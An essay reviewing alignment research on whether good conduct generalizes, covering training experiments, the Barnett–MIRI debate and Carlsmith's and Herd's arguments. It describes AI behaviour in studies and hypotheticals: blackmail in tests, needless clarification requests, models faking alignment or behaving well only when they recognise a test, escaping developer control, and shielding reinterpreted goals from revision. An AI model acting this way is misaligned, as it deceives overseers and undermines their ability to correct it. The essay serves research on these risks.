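OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result in March 2026. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that face a choice and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But the first two scored about the same on realistic conversations, and all three scored about the same when acting as agents. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

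OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of a written specification and left out safety training, so no demonstrations followed the documents. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone worked much less well than documents and demonstrations together. But the lack of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed only by a small amount of general chat training. The content of the documents probably matters too.

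Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on conversations that showed them. Early versions trained on the documents could name the traits when asked about good principles but didn't reliably show them in conversation, which suggests that a model can represent a goal without reliably pursuing it. Training on conversations helped on all four tests in unfamiliar settings, and training on documents helped on most of them. In one test, a role-played client tried to get the model to endorse a delusion.

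Claude has a related gap. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If a model has tied its principles to a character, it may not apply them in a situation that suggests a different character.

Google DeepMind also produced a small goal misgeneralization. The team trained the model on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, and it then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they contained too few clear requests. Like the warehouse demonstrations, they therefore fitted an unintended rule ("always ask") as well as the intended one ("ask when the request is unclear").

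### Should developers broaden the training set?

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on the decisions that matter most, instead of hoping that good conduct in small tasks will extend to them. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model might reinterpret its own goals in response to an argument. Developers would generate many such scenarios and also vary their irrelevant details.

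The essay compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If training covers forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork falls outside that range, but only in its number of tines, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is new in several ways at once. Moving from a chatbot to an AI that runs the world would also be new in several ways at once. Broader training means that more of the cases that matter fall between familiar examples, as the four-tined fork does.

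Several results support the idea. Wang and colleagues' robots did better when training covered more pairs, and Clymer and colleagues often needed only six revealing examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested variety in irrelevant details by adding more varied instructions, and descriptions of tools the model never needed, to chat exercises about harmful requests. The model then improved faster on the temptation tests, even though the exercises still involved no independent action. The improvement was small but significant.

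The essay itself warns that such training could amount to lying. Suppose developers train a system to seek power in thousands of tasks, then train it to conclude at the end that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A system that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the conclusion was a mistake. Broader training is safer when the rest of the training is consistent with it.

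One commenter objected that Anthropic had already tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became better at recognising tests. The essay's author accepted this and called it bad news. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test has learned another shortcut, and unusual, important decisions may look more like tests than anything else it meets. More varied scenarios might be harder to recognise, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for this.

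Another reader asked which dimensions developers should broaden. For forks, one can list tines, materials and angles, but nobody has such a list for text requests, and covering even slightly more of such a large space could require vastly more examples. A third reader asked why developers who could generate good decisions for every new situation wouldn't use that process directly. The author answered that, once trained into a model, the process takes less compute to run and is harder for the model to disregard than a prompt.

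Measurement is the hardest problem. A model may have separate representations of honesty and of honesty only when someone can tell, and training may reinforce the second. Both fit every example that a grader has checked, so adding more checked examples can't distinguish them. Testers can stage a situation in which the model has reason to believe that nobody will check, but the test works only if the model doesn't realise it is staged.

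## The argument that understanding a goal is not having it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's skill at following instructions showed part of this problem to be easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. They replied that they had never considered understanding people to be the hard part.

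Much of the dispute goes back to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story Yudkowsky published in 2007. In it, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a device grants the wish by hurling her out. The wisher didn't specify that she should survive unhurt, or anything else they took for granted. By 2023, GPT-4 rarely made this kind of mistake with ordinary requests.

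### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument has four steps:

1. MIRI's writers expected two separate difficulties. One was to specify human values, which means producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. The other was to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function favours.
2. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't remove the first difficulty, because it might lie about them or stay silent. People need judgements that they can see and use.
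3. GPT-4 provides such judgements. It answers ordinary moral questions about as well as an average person, and it usually does what users mean even if their literal words say something else.
4. Specifying human values is therefore easier than MIRI's writers thought, and they should become somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is solved. He also denied that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand people.

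His evidence for the first step includes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI, for fiction, because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about.

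### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and accurate predictions don't put it there. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* protesting that the story isn't about an AI and that its point is how much information human values contain.

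Bensinger explained why training might improve an AI's beliefs but not its preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, which training can correct, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at chemistry as one that does. One critic replied that developers control the training signal, so they can penalise bad conduct as heavily as bad predictions. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, although its programmers want it to produce diamonds. If it concludes that producing diamonds will help it get more digits, it will produce them and earn the same reward as an AI that wants diamonds.

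Soares doubted that GPT-4's moral judgements would make a good target. He recalled predicting, in about 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers hadn't surprised him. But he expected a bad future if a powerful AI searched for whatever outcome best matched those judgements. Such a search would go far beyond the cases people have judged, and what people value is easy to confuse with what they say they value or what they applaud.

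Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he had explicitly rejected. He also asked why MIRI had used brooms and burning buildings as examples if the real requirement was better-than-human moral judgement. Bensinger replied that the broom example illustrated how hard it is to write down preferences that would lead a powerful AI to fill a cauldron without serious side effects. He said it had never been about understanding language. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but admitted that his careless wording had invited the misreading.

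### Disagreements about history and about fact

The historical question is whether MIRI's writers considered specifying human values a major difficulty in its own right. Barnett's quotations show that they called it difficult. But Soares also warned, in the summary of his paper on the subject, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, so MIRI had distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it long before GPT-4. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. This history doesn't affect what we can infer about GPT-4's goals from its abilities.

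The two sides also disagree about facts, including whether average human judgement is good enough for a powerful AI to optimise. MIRI's writers think the function being optimised has to remain reliable when the AI searches for extreme outcomes. Barnett agreed that this could cause trouble in a superintelligence, but thought that human-level AIs with human-level values could help deal with it.

They also disagree about whether a model's judgements help with training. Barnett suggested using them as the reward for training another AI, and gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working if someone also solved the problem of making the AI adopt the goal. One critic said that this condition was basically the whole alignment problem. Another reply compared the plan to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to do and doesn't solve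 anything. The comparison is a little unfair, because a language model can grade a million attempts at a task, unlike a stranger on the phone.

The deepest factual disagreement is about whether GPT-4 only predicts what people want or also, in some sense, prefers it. One participant asked how anyone could claim to know that it only predicts. GPT-4 is useful because it writes the helpful answer it predicts, so predicting and fulfilling a request might be the same process. Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, this is an empirical question. Researchers could investigate it by altering the model's internal states, but GPT-4's good answers to moral questions can't settle it.

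### If the model understands everything

Even if a later model understood every instruction perfectly, we still wouldn't know its goal, because someone who knows exactly what you want may be pursuing something else, as a con artist does. MIRI's research agenda gives another example. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this knowledge doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

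To see how much the model's success tells us about its goal, suppose that we start with three equally likely possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the tests | After passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues what people ask for | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| It pursues something else, and fails some tests as a result | 1/3 | 0 |
| It pursues something else that leads to the same behaviour in every test | 1/3 | 1/2 |

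If a model passes the tests, our confidence that it pursues what people ask for rises from 33% to 50%. More such tests can't raise it further, because a model of the third kind would pass them too. That kind of model also has to understand its instructions, whether it is deceiving people or its goal happens to match theirs in the tests, so evidence of understanding gives us no reason to favor the first possibility over the third. This is the best argument that systematicity is no evidence about which goal a model pursues.

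How much this matters depends on how likely the third possibility was to begin with. In 2023, one participant argued that GPT-4 wasn't clever enough to keep up a pretence while waiting for a chance to seize power. That seems right, but two different goals can lead to the same behaviour without any pretence, as they did when the CoinRun agent ran to the end of each level.

### Why understanding might still help

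Training can't give a network a goal that the network has no way of representing. A model that already represents what people want has at least cleared this obstacle, and training may then need only to connect the goal to its behaviour. One participant in the 2023 debate explained when this would help. Assume that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, and that each extra bit needed to pick out a goal, given what the model already knows, halves its probability. If K is the number of bits, then:

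odds of the intended goal against a rival = 2^(K of the rival − K of the intended goal)

Some made-up numbers show why a better understanding of the world may or may not improve the odds:

| Model | Bits for the intended goal | Bits for the rival | Odds of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding | 100 | 90 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Better understanding of everything | 20 | 10 | 1 to 1,024 |
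| Better understanding, mostly of human values | 12 | 10 | 1 to 4 |

In the second row, the intended goal and its rival have both become far easier to represent, so their relative likelihood hasn't changed. The intended goal becomes relatively more likely only if its description shrinks by more than the rival's. There may also be many rivals. If a million rival goals each need ten bits more than the intended one, each is about a thousand times less likely, but together they are almost a thousand times more likely.

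In 2024, Beren Millidge argued that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities, which is a reason to expect something like the third row. On this view, an AI's grasp of what is good should hold up in new situations at least as well as its ability to act there. He reasoned that people constantly write about their values, so models learn them with almost no extra training, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about.

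The CoinRun agent, whose skill carried over to new levels while its goal didn't, seems to be a counterexample to Millidge's argument, but it is a poor test of a claim about language models because it was never trained on text about what its designers wanted. Clymer and colleagues' reward models are a better test. They had been trained on a great deal of text and their only task was to judge, yet they did little better than guessing on the shifts that probed for particular mistakes. Millidge's argument would be seriously weakened if recent models often still acted competently in unfamiliar situations but misjudged outcomes.

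In Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese, an explanation the model had already learned influenced which values it acquired from later training, which supports the view that understanding helps. Understanding a goal is therefore some evidence that a model will come to pursue it, provided that later training favours that goal over competing ones. To test this directly, researchers could teach several models the intended goal to different degrees, then give them all the same ambiguous training. If the models that understood the goal best were no more likely to pursue it afterwards, that would remove the main reason for optimism.

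### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if an AI could successfully go rogue there, for example by escaping its developers' control. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs, but on dangerous ones they have to rely on its motives, and they may never get a chance to correct a failure. Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes".

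His outline of a solution has four parts. The AI must follow instructions on safe inputs, it must not be faking its good behaviour, the behaviour must carry over to dangerous inputs, and the instructions must rule out going rogue. He expects the last part to be comparatively easy, since sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would plainly violate most reasonable instructions. A systematic understanding of instructions helps most with the first and last parts, but it does little to show that an AI isn't faking.

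If an AI passes all 10,000 safe tests it is given, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.03%. The tests don't establish a limit for dangerous inputs. Even if the same limit applied, an AI that failed 0.03% of the time would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 dangerous situations.

Carlsmith lists several things that make the leap harder. Developers may reward lies they can't detect, and they can't yet test how an AI would behave in a world where someone had cured cancer. Safe tests also become rarer as an AI grows more capable, because more situations offer it a way to go rogue. But he doesn't think the leap is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also run far more experiments on an AI than anyone could on a friend.

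By definition, nobody can safely test an AI on a dangerous input, so no observation could count against that part of the argument. But the claim that the leap from safe to dangerous inputs is difficult would be weaker if, over several generations of models, behaviour at each level of risk reliably predicted behaviour at the next, and if the same tests identified models that researchers had trained to hide another goal.

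### Models that reason about their own goals

Seth Herd raised a different worry in 2025, about an AI that starts out well-meaning and then thinks about what its goals are. His example is an agent that has to evaluate a product and begins by sorting genuine reviews from fake ones. It then asks why it sorted them, and answers that the user wanted to know whether the product was any good. Asking this is sensible, because an agent that forgets the purpose of a step can waste a lot of work. But the agent could go on to ask why it does what users want, and its training may not have given it a clear answer.

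The agent might conclude that it should help people in the way its creators intended. It might decide that being helpful means carrying out any request in the text it reads, whether or not a person wrote the request. Or it might decide that preventing harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe. Herd thinks we can't yet predict which conclusion the agent would reach. A kind agent may well settle on kind goals, as people usually do, but an AI lacks the brain mechanisms that keep most people's values steady as they grow up.

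Greater systematicity could make this problem worse. A model that can combine "be helpful" with "if I were in charge of the world" can, by reasoning alone, arrive at situations that no training example covered. Its conclusions might then affect how it handles ordinary requests. Herd adds that an agent might try to protect its conclusions from later revision, which would be useful or dangerous depending on whether they were right.

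There was little evidence either way when Herd wrote. He knew of one closely related study, from 2024, which tested whether language models sensibly return from a subgoal to the goal it serves. In a session he had with Claude Opus 4.1, the model came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but one conversation can't show how common such thoughts are or whether a model would act on them.

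Researchers could have many copies of an agent reason at length about their goals, let them remember their conclusions, and compare their behaviour on new tasks before and after. Herd's worry would look much less serious if nearly all of them settled on the goals their developers intended. It would also look less serious if some reached alarming conclusions but behaved as before.

### Has anyone solved the problem of conveying intent?

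An essay published in 2026 argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they want, and that most older arguments about AI risk assumed this was impossible. It quotes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory. Language models learn what the word means from how people use it. Developers can then train them to act on that understanding, using examples of good responses or written principles.

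One piece of evidence is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The essay also describes a child who asks where to find the farm the family dog went to. A language model worked out that it should tell the child to ask their parents, whereas a machine that took the question literally might have looked for farms.

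The essay's conclusion is more modest than its opening suggests. It calls alignment tractable but not solved, and admits that users can still trick models into abandoning their values. It also points out that today's models are the easiest case, because they have little long-term memory and only have to stay aligned for a short time.

The essay argues convincingly that models understand what people mean, since today's models seldom misread an everyday request as badly as the device in Yudkowsky's story did. Its case that developers can load values into a model is weaker. InstructGPT's raters compared answers, so their preference shows that the model carried out requests well, but not what it would pursue in a different kind of situation. The early Gemini models could name their intended traits but did not reliably show them. The essay also cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models'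 values generalize much as people's do, but many models hardly show that effect.

The claim about meaning would be wrong if current models often took ordinary requests literally when the intention was obvious. A model would count against the claim about values if it correctly explained what people want in a new situation and was able to do it, but pursued something else. A few such cases would not refute an essay that claims only partial success. Such cases would do much more damage if they stayed just as common while each new generation of models understood people better.
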